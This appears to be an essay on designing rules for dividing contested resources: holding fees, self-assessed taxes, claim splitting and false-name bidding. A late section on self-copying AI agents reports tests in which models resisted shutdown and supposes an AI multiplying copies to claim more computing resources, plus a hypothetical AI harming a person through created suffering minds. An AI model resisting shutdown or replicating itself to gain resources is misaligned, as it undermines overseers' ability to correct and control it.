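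An individual with a lot at stake can still lose to a stronger claimant. In 2026 YouTube removed musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a Bulgarian folk song after a complaint from Media Nov Records, a company that runs 500 YouTube channels. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, notes that the recording was five years old and the company had existed for about one year. YouTube refused to process two objections from Shokin. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels*, the company withdrew its complaint only after journalists contacted it, and said it still intended to take legal action.

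Making the loser pay both sides' costs would discourage baseless complaints, but it can also deter people who are probably right. Suppose a challenge costs A 5 and has an 80% chance of recovering 10. If each side pays its own costs, A gains 3 on average and brings the challenge. If the loser pays and the other side spends 50 on lawyers, A loses 3 on average and doesn't bring it. The stronger party can therefore deter a challenge just by spending more.

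A cap on the costs a loser has to pay would help A. A small deposit that objectors get back unless their objection proves baseless would also help, because it would make repeated harassment more expensive without risking anyone's financial ruin. But a deposit large enough to matter to a company with 500 channels would probably be too large for a musician with one recording.

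## Taxes on claimed holdings

Unlike objections, audits and use requirements, a tax on claimed holdings doesn't depend on somebody examining a claim. Claimants pay each year for whatever they claim, and give up what isn't worth the payment to them. Nobody has to find out how much they need or how they use what they hold, so a holder can keep a resource unused by paying the tax.

A tax on claimed holdings can be a flat fee, which is the same amount for every unit, or a self-assessed tax, which is a percentage of a price the owner names. Under a self-assessed tax, the owner must sell to anyone who offers that price.

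### A fee on every unit

In the running example, suppose the administrator charges 0.3 for each unit claimed. The fee deters exaggeration just as a queue that wasted 0.3 per unit did, so neither agent gains by over-claiming if the other is honest. Any fee between 0.2 (the value of an unneeded unit) and 1 (the value of a needed one) has this effect, whatever the division rule. If the fee were above 1, nobody would claim anything.

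The queue wasted 27 of a total value of 90. The fee takes the same 27 from the agents, but the administrator receives it and can return it. If the administrator splits the 27 equally, each agent recovers half of every fee it pays, so the net charge for an extra unit is 0.15, which is too low to deter over-claiming. If the administrator gives A's payments to B and B's to A, the charge stays at 0.3. A then ends up with 51 and B with 39, and both are better off than with free claims, which left them with 50 and 34. With a hundred claimants, an equal split would return only a hundredth of each fee to the agent that paid it, which would barely reduce the charge.

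A fee on claims keeps an agent honest only if it expects the others to be honest. If B claimed 100 under the proportional rule, A would have to exaggerate to get close to 60. The administrator can avoid this by charging for the units awarded and dividing the stock by equal awards, which by Sprumont's theorem makes honesty a dominant strategy.

The fee is hard to set because it has to lie between the value of a surplus unit and the value of a needed one, and the administrator can see neither. A price that was once reasonable can also become far too low. The American mining law of 1872 let claim holders buy the land under their claims for 2.50 or 5 dollars an acre, about what western grazing and farm land was worth at the time. The government was still selling at those prices in 1986. *The Mining Law of 1872 Needs Revision* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, describes buyers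 who paid 42,500 dollars for 17,000 acres and sold the land to oil companies weeks later for 37 million.

### What a fee did to mining claims

The same law provides a real-world test of a flat fee. It lets people stake claims of about 20 acres on open federal land and mine them for metals such as gold and copper. Until the early 1990s, a holder had to do at least $100 worth of work on each claim every year to keep it. GAO reviewed 100 sworn statements about such work from 1987. Much of the work, such as mending fences, removing litter and putting up signs, brought the claims no closer to producing anything. Officials found it hard to check whether the work had been done. Occasionally, holders with no immediate plan to mine tore up the land to look as if they had complied.

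GAO recommended a yearly holding fee instead, and predicted that holders of idle claims would let some of them go. About 1.2 million claims were active at the time. GAO warned in a later report that some holders wanted to profit by holding out for payment from people who needed the land for other purposes, much as B claims units to sell to A.

Congress introduced a fee of 100 dollars per claim in October 1992. Payments for the first two years were both due by 31 August 1993 (Federal Register, 1994). Congress then extended the fee, and holders who don't pay on time now lose their claims automatically.

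Causey (2007), in *Mining Claim Activity on Federal Land in the United States*, found that active mining claims fell by about 63% between 1988 and 1993. A government table, *Recordation of mining claims, Public Law 94-579*, lists 306,520 claims at the end of the 1996 fiscal year, about a quarter of GAO's figure.

A fee of 100 dollars could do this even though it replaced 100 dollars' worth of work, because many idle claims had probably cost almost nothing to keep. A holder could meet the old work requirement with a statement about signs and litter that nobody could easily check.

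The decline had other causes besides the fee. Causey notes that it began after 1988, that metal prices were falling, and that the former Soviet bloc and China had opened to mining investment. Exploration was shrinking outside the United States too. These changes happened over several years, but Causey and Frank's *Mining Claim Activity on Federal Land in the Contiguous United States* shows a sharp spike in abandoned claims in 1992, the year Congress passed the fee. They think the fee probably contributed to the spike. That seems right, but these counts can't show how many of the claims would have lapsed anyway.

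A fee that removes idle claims is not worth having if it also ruins working miners. The Bureau of Land Management's *Mining Claims; Maintenance and Location Fees* (1994) reports no substantial evidence that this was happening, although the agency was defending its own rule. More reassuringly, when metal prices rose after 2002, people staked more claims than they dropped, even though they still had to pay the fee.

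The yearly fee is now 200 dollars. According to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM announces adjustments to mining location and maintenance fees*, claims on loose deposits such as gravel owe that amount for every 20 acres or part of 20 acres, so a 45-acre claim owes 600 dollars. The Bureau's *Public Land Statistics 2025* (2026) lists 126.9 million dollars in holding fees for the 2025 fiscal year, which equals about 635,000 payments of 200 dollars. Some claims owe several payments, so this isn't a count of claims, but it suggests that people hold many more than they did in 1996. The law adjusts the fee for inflation but not for the minerals' expected value, so a fee that discourages speculators when metal prices are low will discourage fewer of them when prices rise.

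### When one claimant is richer

Under a flat fee, each claimant weighs a unit against a sum of money, which matters less to a richer claimant. Suppose B is so rich that paying 0.3 matters to it no more than paying 0.03 matters to A. An unneeded unit is worth 0.2 to B, so under the proportional rule B claims all 100. A's best reply is to claim about 83, because each further unit claimed would win it less than 0.3 of a unit, which isn't worth the fee.

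B then gets 54.8 units and A gets 45.2, although A needs twice as much as B. The fee has restrained only A, and the total value is 80.2, compared with 84 when claims were free. The equal awards rule limits the loss, because B can't get more than 50 units as long as A claims at least 50. If the administrator charges for awards rather than claims, A declares 60, B declares 100, each gets 50, and the total value returns to 84.

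The administrator could scale the fee to each agent's wealth. If it charged B ten times as much, or 3 per unit, both agents would claim honestly. But it would have to know how rich each agent was, and a rich agent could hide its wealth or claim through a poorer one.

Mining law relies on the number of claims a person holds, which is easier to observe. A holder of ten or fewer can apply to do the old 100 dollars' worth of work instead of paying the fee. *Hardrock Mining, the 1872 Law, and the U.S. Economy* (Gelb, 1994) describes a bill, passed by the Senate in 1993, that would have exempted holders of up to ten claims completely and holders of 11 to 50 partly. Exemptions like these help poor prospectors, but also millionaires with ten claims. If the whole exemption ends at ten, a holder who adds an eleventh claim must pay for all eleven, or 1,100 dollars at the original rate. That gives the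 holder a good reason to register the eleventh in a relative's name, unless the law counts relatives' claims together.

Giving every agent the same number of tokens and charging in those instead of money achieves little when there is only one resource to claim. Because the tokens can't buy anything else, both agents spend all of theirs and get 50 units each. Token spending can reveal need only if agents have to choose between several resources, or between claiming now and claiming later.

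### Letting owners name the price

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed a self-assessed tax in 1965 to raise revenue. Owners would state what their property was worth and pay tax on that figure, and anyone could buy the property for the stated amount. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, support the tax for a different reason. An ordinary owner can hold out for more than a holding is worth to them, which drives away some buyers who would make better use of it. The tax discourages this because owners who state a higher price pay more tax.

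Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, work out how high the tax should be. Suppose a holding is worth v to its owner, who declares a price p and pays tax at a rate t on it. One buyer then arrives. The owner doesn't know what the holding is worth to the buyer, only that the chance of its being less than any amount x is F(x). The buyer pays p if the holding is worth more than that to them. The owner therefore expects

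p(1 − F(p)) + vF(p) − tp

The first term is the income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the holding if there is no sale, and the third is the tax. The best price satisfies

p − v = (1 − F(p) − t) / f(p)

where f(p) measures how likely the buyer's value is to lie close to p. The left-hand side is the exaggeration. It is zero when t equals 1 − F(v), which is the chance that the holding is worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

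For example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and v is 0.4. The owner declares 0.7 with no tax, 0.55 at a rate of 0.3, and exactly 0.4 at a rate of 0.6. At a rate of 0.8, the owner declares only 0.3.

Weyl and Zhang explain the result by treating the owner as a trader on both sides of the market. The owner sells to the buyer with some probability and in effect buys back a share t of the holding from the government, both at the declared price. At a tax rate t of 0.6 and a declared price of 0.4, the chance of a sale is also 0.6. Raising the price by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the expected income from a sale and 0.006 to the tax, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating.

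No single tax rate leads every owner to declare what their holding is worth to them. At a rate of 0.6, an owner who values the holding at 0.8 declares 0.6, and there is a 20% chance that the holding goes to a buyer who values it less than the owner does. So the owners who value their holdings most under-declare and risk losing them. In Weyl and Zhang's simulations, a rate equal to the average chance of a sale still comes close to assigning assets to the people who value them most.

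### A lower price does not mean a smaller claim

The tax applies to the price that owners declare, whereas over-claiming concerns how much they hold. Suppose a squatter owns 10,000 internet names and asks 500 dollars for each. At a tax rate of 2.5% a year, the bill is 125,000 dollars. If the squatter sells only 100 names a year, the income is 50,000 dollars, which doesn't cover the tax. But the squatter can reduce the bill to 1,250 dollars without giving up any names by declaring them at 5 dollars each.

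Anyone who wants one of the names would still be much better off, because they could buy it for 5 dollars. Names that nobody wants would stay with the squatter and do little harm. A flat annual fee of 10 dollars per name would limit the holding more directly, since it would cost the squatter 100,000 dollars a year whatever prices they declared.

The size of the tax bill matters more to an owner who wants to be sure of keeping everything. Suppose A and B have each received 50 units after claiming 100, and they declare prices for one year's use. B wants to keep its 20 surplus units as a reserve. A is 10 units short and would pay up to 1 for each, so B has to declare all 20 at 1 or more. At a tax rate of 0.3, this costs B at least 6 a year, which is more than the 4 the reserve is worth to it. At a rate of 0.1, it can cost as little as 2, so B keeps the reserve.

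The tax discourages over-claiming much less if the owner knows what the buyer will pay. If B would be happy to sell 10 units, it can declare them at just under 1 each, and A will buy them. A 10% tax takes about 1 of the 10 that B receives, leaving it with 0.9 a unit, compared with only 0.6 when they bargained freely. B is committed to its declared price and A can't bargain it down, so the scheme makes over-claiming more profitable in this case. The tax rate that encourages honest pricing would be 100% here, because a sale is certain. The tax therefore suits markets with many possible buyers better than a boundary between two neighbours who know each other's needs.

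### The effect on investment

Owners who improve a holding have to declare a higher price to avoid losing it too cheaply, and then they pay tax on the increase. If an improvement adds 100 to the holding's value for any potential owner, a 10% tax leaves the owner with 90 of that. The owner won't make the improvement if it costs 95, although it would be worthwhile without the tax.

Weyl and Zhang accept this objection but show that a low tax is still worthwhile. A low tax prevents only improvements that were barely worth making. The sales it causes are much more valuable, because the buyers were willing to pay almost the inflated price. As the rate rises, the lost improvements become more valuable and the extra sales less so. The best rate is therefore above zero but below the rate that makes declarations honest.

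The table continues the example of an owner who values a holding at 0.4. It assumes that adding x to the holding's value costs 2x². The declared price excludes the value of improvements, which is added on top.

| Tax rate | Declared price | Gain from trade | Net gain from improvements | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.283 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.260 |
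| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.045 | 0.220 |

The best rate here is half the rate that would make owners declare honestly. Cheaper or more valuable opportunities for improvement would push it lower. Weyl and Zhang recommend a similar rule of thumb, setting the yearly tax at half the rate at which assets of that kind now change hands. If owners sell about 5% of them each year, the tax should be 2.5%. They calculate that this would raise the value people get from a typical durable asset by about 4%. That figure is a prediction from a model fitted loosely to existing markets, and nobody has measured it in practice. Posner and Weyl would set a lower rate where the value of a holding depends heavily on investments that outsiders can't easily see.

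### Buyers the owner does not want

A duty to sell is more alarming when the holding is a home. Greg (2025), in *Mobile Home Parks, Harberger Auctions, and The Hold-Up Problem*, supports taxing land but opposes doing it this way. He grew up in a mobile home. These homes are very expensive to move once in place, so if an investor buys the park and raises the ground rent, residents have to pay or abandon their homes.

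He argues that a self-assessed tax on land alone would put every homeowner in that position. Suppose you have a house worth 80,000 dollars and declare the land under it at 10,000, so a 7% tax comes to 700 dollars a year. A buyer could take the land for 10,000 and get the house as well. You could protect yourself by declaring 90,000, but your tax would rise to 6,300.

In some versions of the scheme, the owner can refuse an offer by paying tax on the amount offered. Greg thinks an offer of 20,000 dollars would still force a sale, because the owner couldn't afford twice the tax. But doubling the tax would add only 700 dollars a year, and most people who could find the money would pay it to keep an 80,000-dollar house. The threat is serious if the owner can't find the money or the bids keep rising.

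The obvious remedy is to have owners declare a single price for house and land together. They would then get full compensation, but the tax would fall on buildings and discourage construction. Alternatively, an official could value the house separately. Greg replies that an official who can value houses can value land too, which removes the main reason for letting owners value it themselves.

A buyer may also want to harm the owner. Greg imagines a large technology company that buys a small rival's premises to shut it down. The rival can protect itself by declaring a price that covers the damage. Suppose its workshop would sell for 200,000 dollars on the open market, and losing it would cost the business another 300,000. If the rival declares 500,000, a hostile buyer has to cover the whole loss. But at a rate of 2.5%, the rival's tax rises from 5,000 to 12,500 dollars a year, to guard against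 a purchase that may never happen. The declared price also doesn't compensate the rival's customers, who could lose out from having one less firm to choose from.

Posner and Weyl say the tax faces practical challenges, including people's attachment to their property and the disruption that forced sales cause to their plans. They expect it to be easiest to apply to domain names and broadcast frequencies. Greg also accepts it for intellectual property, frequencies and orbital positions. Squatters and speculative filers have claimed huge numbers of these assets, and owners can usually give them up without losing a home. The tax doesn't help set boundaries around a person's body or private life, because those should not be open to any bidder.

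### Holdings that are worth more together

Some holdings lose much of their value if a buyer takes only part of them. Suppose a farmer has two fields that share a well, and so are worth 100 together but only 40 each on their own. Losing one field would leave the farmer with a holding worth 40 instead of 100, so the farmer has to declare each field at 60 to avoid a loss. The farmer is then taxed on 120, although the two fields are worth only 100.

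If the farmer may declare one price for both fields, the tax falls on the correct amount. But bundling also gives owners a new way to protect an over-claim. Suppose B bundles all its 50 units and declares them at 34, which is what they are worth to B. A needs only 10 more units and values the whole bundle at 18, with 10 for the units it needs and 8 for the other 40. A won't pay 34, so B keeps its surplus without exaggerating the bundle's value.

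The administrator could forbid bundles unless the parts belong together, but then someone has to decide which parts do. That is the original problem of where a boundary should lie, which the tax was supposed to let the administrator avoid.

The duty to sell helps a buyer who wants to combine the holdings of several owners. One owner can normally stop a developer who needs ten neighbouring plots by holding out for an enormous price. Under a self-assessed tax, each owner has already declared a price, and anyone who declares an enormous one pays tax on it every year.

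### Making both kinds of lie expensive

Epstein (2014), in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, argues that the penalties in any such scheme "must bite both ways". Punishing owners who declare too little achieves nothing if they can safely declare too much, and vice versa. The scheme also has to restrain whoever can force a sale, which makes it harder to design.

Greg describes a toll with both penalties, which Denmark charged in the 16th century on ships passing through the Øresund. Captains declared the value of their cargo and paid a percentage of it, and the Danish crown could buy the cargo at the declared price. Declaring a high value raised the toll, but a captain who declared a low one risked losing the cargo for that price. A captain who had meant to sell the goods anyway lost little if the crown bought them at a fair price.

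The second penalty works only if a purchase is likely enough. Following a proposal by the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, Taiwan had landowners declare the value of their land, but only the government could force a sale. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied the declarations from 1954 to 1977 and found that most owners declared less than the market value. They did so mainly because the chance of the government taking a plot was much lower than the tax rate.

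Suppose owners pay a yearly tax of 1.5% of the value they declare for their land, and the government takes one plot in a thousand each year at the declared price, whatever that price is. An owner who declares 10,000 dollars less saves 150 dollars in tax each year and loses 10 dollars in compensation on average. The same is true of the next 10,000 dollars, so the owner should declare as little as the law allows. If the chance of losing the land were higher than the tax rate, the owner should declare as much as possible. Neither case gives the owner a reason to declare the true value. For that, the tax needs buyers who are more likely to buy when the declared price is lower.

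Property owners in Taiwan behaved much as Weyl and Zhang's formula predicts, which is good evidence for the theory's account of incentives. Their behavior doesn't show that the full scheme would work, because private buyers couldn't take part. When Epstein wrote, no active property market had adopted self-assessment with such penalties, even as an experiment.

Weyl and Zhang mention an existing related practice in horse racing. Other owners can buy any horse in a claiming race at a price fixed in advance for that race. An owner who enters a good horse in a cheap race will probably win but may lose the horse, while one who enters a poor horse in an expensive race will keep it but probably win nothing. This discourages owners from both understating and overstating a horse's value, and it works without a tax because plenty of people at the track can judge a horse and are ready to buy one.

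## Rules on who may claim and what may be claimed

Taxes, audits and use requirements apply to claims that people have already made. An administrator can also limit claims in advance by deciding who counts as one claimant and what a claim may cover.

Counting claimants matters under any rule that treats them equally. Suppose A and B each claim all 100 units and get 50 each under equal awards. If B registers a second name that also claims 100, the rule divides the stock three ways, so B gets 66.7 units and A gets 33.3. Total value falls from 84 to 70.7. With nine names, B would get 90 units. Among a hundred claimants, a second name would almost double an agent's ceiling, from 1 unit to 1.98.

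### Splitting and merging

Splitting a claim can bring in more money even when each claimant has a proven claim of fixed size. Suppose one creditor is owed 60 and another 100, but only 100 is available. The creditor owed 100 could transfer half its claim to a shell company, so that two creditors are owed 50 each. The table shows how much the original claim of 100 then brings in.

| Rule | As one claim of 100 | As two claims of 50 |
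|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Equal awards | 50 | 66.7 |
| Equal losses, TAL-1/N | 70 | 60 |

The equal-awards rule rewards splitting a claim because each new claimant gets a separate cap. Under the equal-losses rule, every claimant bears the same loss, so a claimant who splits in two bears it twice. This discourages splitting but rewards merging. Two creditors owed 50 each would gain 10 between them by combining their claims.

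Barry O'Neill, who introduced the formal model of these problems in 1982, looked for a rule under which neither trick ever changes the total award. Zumer and colleagues report that he proved that only the proportional rule qualifies among rules that hand out the whole stock, treat equal claims equally, ignore anyone who claims nothing, and never let a tiny change in a claim cause a sudden jump in the awards.

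Suppose the stock and the total of all claims are fixed. If a claim of 2 earned more than two claims of 1, people would merge, and if it earned less, they would split. It must therefore earn exactly twice as much as a claim of 1. Likewise, a claim of 50 must earn fifty times as much, so every unit claimed earns the same.

*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2003) studies the related case in which a fixed group of claimants shift parts of their claims among themselves. An equal split also prevents them from gaining this way, because shifting claims doesn't change the number of claimants. But it is ruled out if people who claim nothing must get nothing. Claimants can still gain from an equal split by adding names, since each new name gets a full share.

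*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) finds the same trade-off in a family of rules that runs smoothly from equal awards, through the proportional rule, to equal losses. Rules on the equal-awards side never reward merging, and those on the equal-losses side never reward splitting. The proportional rule is the only one that rewards neither.

This puts an administrator in a difficult position, because unless honest proof is free, the proportional rule doesn't guarantee that claimants report the size of their claims honestly. TAL-1/N works much better when proof is costly, but in the example it rewards merging. That may be the smaller problem, because merging takes at least two claimants who trust each other to share the proceeds, while anyone can split a claim alone.

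O'Neill's result also gives little protection when agents choose their own claims. It covers a creditor who splits one debt of 100 into two debts of 50, but B can use a second name to claim another 100 units. Under the proportional rule, B then has two claims of 100 to A's one and receives 66.7 units, the same as under equal awards. To prevent this, the administrator needs proof of each claim, or a limit on the total one person may claim under all their names. Enforcing such a limit requires knowing which names belong to the same person.

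### False names

It is hard to tell online whether several identities belong to one person. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, studied bidders who use several email addresses to pose as several people in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. In this auction, bidders state what each combination of items is worth to them. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value, and each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the others get. If each bidder uses only one name, no bidder can gain by misstating its values.

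An example in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows how a bidder can pay less by using a second name. Suppose a rival offers 5 for two items together and nothing for either alone. A bidder who values the pair at 8 would win it with an honest bid and pay 5. If the bidder instead poses as two people, each offering 4 for a different item, both bids win. Without one of these bids, the rival would win and get a value of 5. With it, the other false name gets a value of 4. Each name therefore pays the difference of 1, and the bidder pays 2 in total.

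The same trick works for a bidder who values the pair at only 3. The bidder also pays 2, gains 1, and wins the items over a rival who values them more.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can both resist false names and always produce an efficient allocation. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of m items that resists false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth when there are nine items.

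These are worst cases, and false names don't always help. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder can't gain from them in a VCG auction if the other bidders, taken together, value an extra item less the more they already hold. A and B meet this condition because they value needed units more than unneeded ones. If B bid honestly and won 30 units, it would pay 6, because those units would have been worth 0.2 each to A. If B instead used two false names that won 15 units each, each would pay 3, so B would save nothing. But many holdings are worth more together, like the two fields that share a well, and the proof doesn't cover them.

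People can also abandon false names. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers bidders who wait for the result and then refuse to pay under some of their names. Where identities are easy to create, people can usually discard them without worrying about their reputation or a lawsuit. Fining or banning a false name therefore has little effect unless its owner had to leave a deposit first.

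The administrator could charge for extra names. If A and B each claim everything under equal awards, a second name is worth 3.3 to B, which already has more than it needs, but 11.3 to A, which is 10 units short. With a fee of 4 per extra name, only A would buy one. A would then get 66.7 units and B 33.3, which raises total value from 84 to 92, not counting the fee. But such a fee is as hard to set as a fee on units and favours the rich in the same way.

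### Agents that can copy themselves

Counting bodies can in principle reveal that one person is posing as several, but AI systems have no bodies to count. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and many of these systems disappear once the job is done. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18. If 100 units were divided equally among these 18 and one other claimant, the 18 would together get 94.7.

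Arbel and colleagues separate two problems. Thin identity means connecting each action to a responsible human. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty for bad behaviour falls on the agent responsible.

It isn't safe to assume either that all copies of a model form one such unit or that each copy is separate. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests of whether AI models resist shutdown. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. This suggests that at least some models give weight to the survival of their copies.

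They propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court. A public registry would list its owners and the digital keys that identify its actions. The AI with the main key could give other AIs limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to 100 dollars. The law would treat anything an AI did with these credentials as the A-corp's own act, and would not recognise any AI outside an A-corp.

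Under this scheme, nobody has to decide which copies are the same agent. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the AI that holds the main key has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its property and fail. Those that survive should behave much like single agents. Making a copy brings in no new resources, because the original has to support the copy from what the A-corp already owns.

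If a scheme gave every A-corp a share of some resource, owners could get more of it by founding more A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the expense of registering and funding each one to prevent this. They note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T doesn't receive a free allowance for each subsidiary. An administrator could instead count the human owners, since the registry names them, but people could then claim through friends and relatives.

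Penalties may also be too weak. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have invested in the A-corp. Courts could hold owners liable for more if an A-corp had too little capital or was a cover for fraud. The AIs may have little to lose as well, because the human owner could take all the assets and close the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, partly because some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. They think the law will eventually have to require registration. They also promise to address the problem of criminals who evade punishment by switching identities, but the article's replies to objections don't cover it. Auctions face the same difficulty with bidders who abandon their false names.

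### Claims over other people's affairs

After identifying the claimants, an administrator must also decide what they may claim. People can claim what is inside their own boundaries, such as their bodies and thoughts, but they can also claim a say over what others do among themselves. Claims of this second kind are open-ended, and Friedman expects open-ended claims to conflict.

A veto can also be very profitable. If B had a recognised veto over A's use of 60 units of water, those units would be worth nothing to A without B's consent. Under the Nash bargaining solution, A would pay B 30 for permission, even if A's use of the water had no effect on B.

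When many people hold vetoes, few deals can go through. Suppose each member of a community of 100 has a 1% chance of objecting to any deal between two others. If the other 98 members all have a veto, someone will block about 63% of deals. In a community of 1,000, someone will block almost every deal.

Limiting everyone to claims over their own inside would prevent this, but it would leave a serious gap. In Cederborg's *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), a powerful AI wants to hurt a man called Steve without crossing his boundary. The AI never affects what he does or experiences, or obtains private information about him. It can still create minds that he would care about and make them suffer, without telling him.

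Some philosophers would say that Steve isn't harmed if he never finds out. But most people would object to someone they loved being treated this way, even if that person never found out.

Extending Steve's boundary to everything he cares about wouldn't work, because everyone else would need the same extension, and two people might want to treat the same historical monument in incompatible ways. Cederborg proposes a narrower extension for an AI that acts on its own and takes its goals from billions of people. Steve's boundary should include the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI will adopt. The boundary has to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt him, because an AI that wanted to would probably find a way that the boundary's designers had not foreseen.

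Everyone can have this protection at once, because it limits the AI's goals for each person without giving anyone control over the monument. Cederborg considers it necessary but far from sufficient. He accepts that it will often be unclear whether a design provides it, but thinks designers can still reject any that clearly don't.

Cederborg also describes Gregg, who sincerely believes that most people are heretics and that any powerful AI must hurt them as much as possible. Gregg rejects every arrangement that spares them, including any fallback in case negotiations fail. If two people like Gregg consider each other heretics, no fallback is acceptable to both. Asking what they would agree to behind a veil of ignorance helps only if the veil changes their moral beliefs.

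This is a problem for Critch's suggestion that people might agree on a fallback in that way. According to Cederborg, it also undermines Dalrymple's proposal to consider only AI actions that everyone finds at least as good as having no AI, because two people like Gregg among billions are enough to rule out every action.

The best argument for letting agents make claims over other people's affairs is that some victims can't make claims for themselves. Infants, animals and minds that an AI has created so that it can torment them need someone else to object for them. Other agents couldn't object for them if each agent could make claims only about what is inside its own boundary.

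Gregg's demand may be as sincere as Steve's and more strongly felt. A scheme that gave weight to strong feelings about other people would have to give Gregg at least part of what he wants. It would also encourage others to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

Much of this conflict disappears if the victims have boundaries too and other people may defend those boundaries. Steve could then object on behalf of the created minds, provided that the scheme recognised them as claimants. Gregg's demand would fail because meeting it requires crossing other people's boundaries. But this doesn't settle disputes over things like the monument, which people would have to resolve some other way, such as by a vote. The scheme also can't depend on everyone's consent, since Gregg will never give his.

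### Why bodies and minds need stronger protection

Recognising a boundary also leaves open how strongly to protect what is inside it. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described three forms of protection. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you hold must get your consent and pay your price. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your consent if they pay compensation set by someone else, such as a court. If a holding is inalienable, you can't sell it even if you want to.

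A self-assessed tax resembles a liability rule, except that the owner sets the price. A use-it-or-lose-it rule gives the owner less protection because it offers no compensation.

Either rule would have appalling results if applied to bodies. Many people can live with one kidney, so an inspector might call the other idle. Under a self-assessed tax of 2.5%, someone who declared a price of $1 million for a kidney to deter buyers would owe $25,000 a year. Someone who couldn't afford that would have to declare a lower price, and might lose the kidney to a richer person.

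The need standard doesn't prevent this either. If a patient would gain 1 from a kidney and its healthy holder would lose only 0.2, moving it raises total value, just as moving B's surplus water to A does. Anyone who rejects the forced transfer must think that people have a claim to their bodies that doesn't depend on need. One reason to think so is that people who could lose parts of their bodies or minds would have no safe fallback if they refused a deal, and would have to bargain over everything else under threat.

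A ban on voluntary sales is harder to justify. Calabresi and Melamed consider that people may suffer when they see someone else sell a kidney or enter slavery. A ban based only on that distress would be a claim over other people's affairs. Better reasons are that desperate people may accept terrible terms, and that someone who agrees to slavery loses the power to refuse anything later.

A ban on sales should still allow consent. Many countries, for example, let people donate a kidney but not sell one.

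### An equal core and a priced outer zone

One way to combine these kinds of protection is to divide holdings into two tiers. Everyone would hold an equal core for free, and could not sell any of it or lose it through a forced sale or disuse. The core would include a person's body and mind, and perhaps a small amount of whatever people need to live. Everything else would belong to an outer zone, where people would pay for what they held.

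In the running example, suppose each agent has a core of 20 units. The administrator divides the other 60 by equal awards and charges 0.3 for each unit awarded. A takes 40 and B takes 10, which covers both needs and brings total value to 90. If each agent receives the other's payments, A ends up with 51 and B with 39, the same as with a fee on every unit. The core matters if an agent has no money, because that agent still gets 20 units.

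A larger core protects poor agents better but leaves fewer units for those with greater needs. Nobody may sell core units, so an agent who needs more can't buy another's surplus.

| Core for each agent | A's units | B's units | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 92 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 88 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 84 |

The administrator can't observe these needs and may choose a core that is too large. In this example, a core that is somewhat too small does little harm as long as both agents can pay.

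If claims in the outer zone have proof behind them, the administrator could divide it in proportion to those claims instead of charging for it. With a share α of the stock E in the core, N claimants, and claims c_i that total C, each agent then gets

award = αE / N + (1 − α)E × c_i / C

Ju and colleagues show that, under this formula, no group of existing claimants can gain by shifting claims among themselves. They also prove that, with three or more claimants, only rules of this kind have this property and also meet several other conditions. One of those conditions is that dividing the stock in two parts gives the same awards as dividing it all at once.

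But the formula doesn't protect against new names, and a free core makes them more attractive. If every name comes with 20 free units, five names use up the whole stock. This problem arises with water and with computing time for AI systems, but not with bodies and minds, because an invented person has neither. If every copy of an AI were entitled to enough computing time to keep running, the AI could enlarge its allowance by copying itself. A scheme should therefore give free resources only to claimants that somebody can reliably count.

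### Who draws the line between the tiers

Agents could instead over-claim by exaggerating what belongs in their core. Holdings inside the core are free and secure, so everyone has a reason to say that theirs belong there. If A and B could each declare the size of their core, both would declare 100. A company might call its customer data its memory, and a landowner might call an estate part of who he is.

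Agents have less incentive to over-claim if the same boundary applies to everyone, because anyone who argues for a larger core is also arguing for everyone else to have one. Suppose A and B must choose between a core of 20 units and one of 50. If each receives the other's fees, they end up with 51 and 39 under the smaller core and 50 and 34 under the larger one, so both prefer the smaller. If the administrator keeps the fees, the smaller core leaves them with only 48 and 27, and both prefer the larger one, although it produces less total value once the fees are counted.

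A common line can still favour some people. If the core includes everyone's home, someone with a mansion gets far more free space than someone with a single room. For things that come in amounts, the rule should therefore give everyone the same amount. People may also lobby to include a kind of holding that only they have, so the core should contain only kinds of protection that everyone can have at once.

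Everyone can control their own body, and everyone can have the say that Cederborg wants Steve to have over an AI's preferences about Steve. A stock of 100 units can provide a core of 20 units each for five people, but not for six. Two people can't both have sole control of the monument, so sole control of it doesn't belong in the core. Gregg's demand doesn't belong in either tier.

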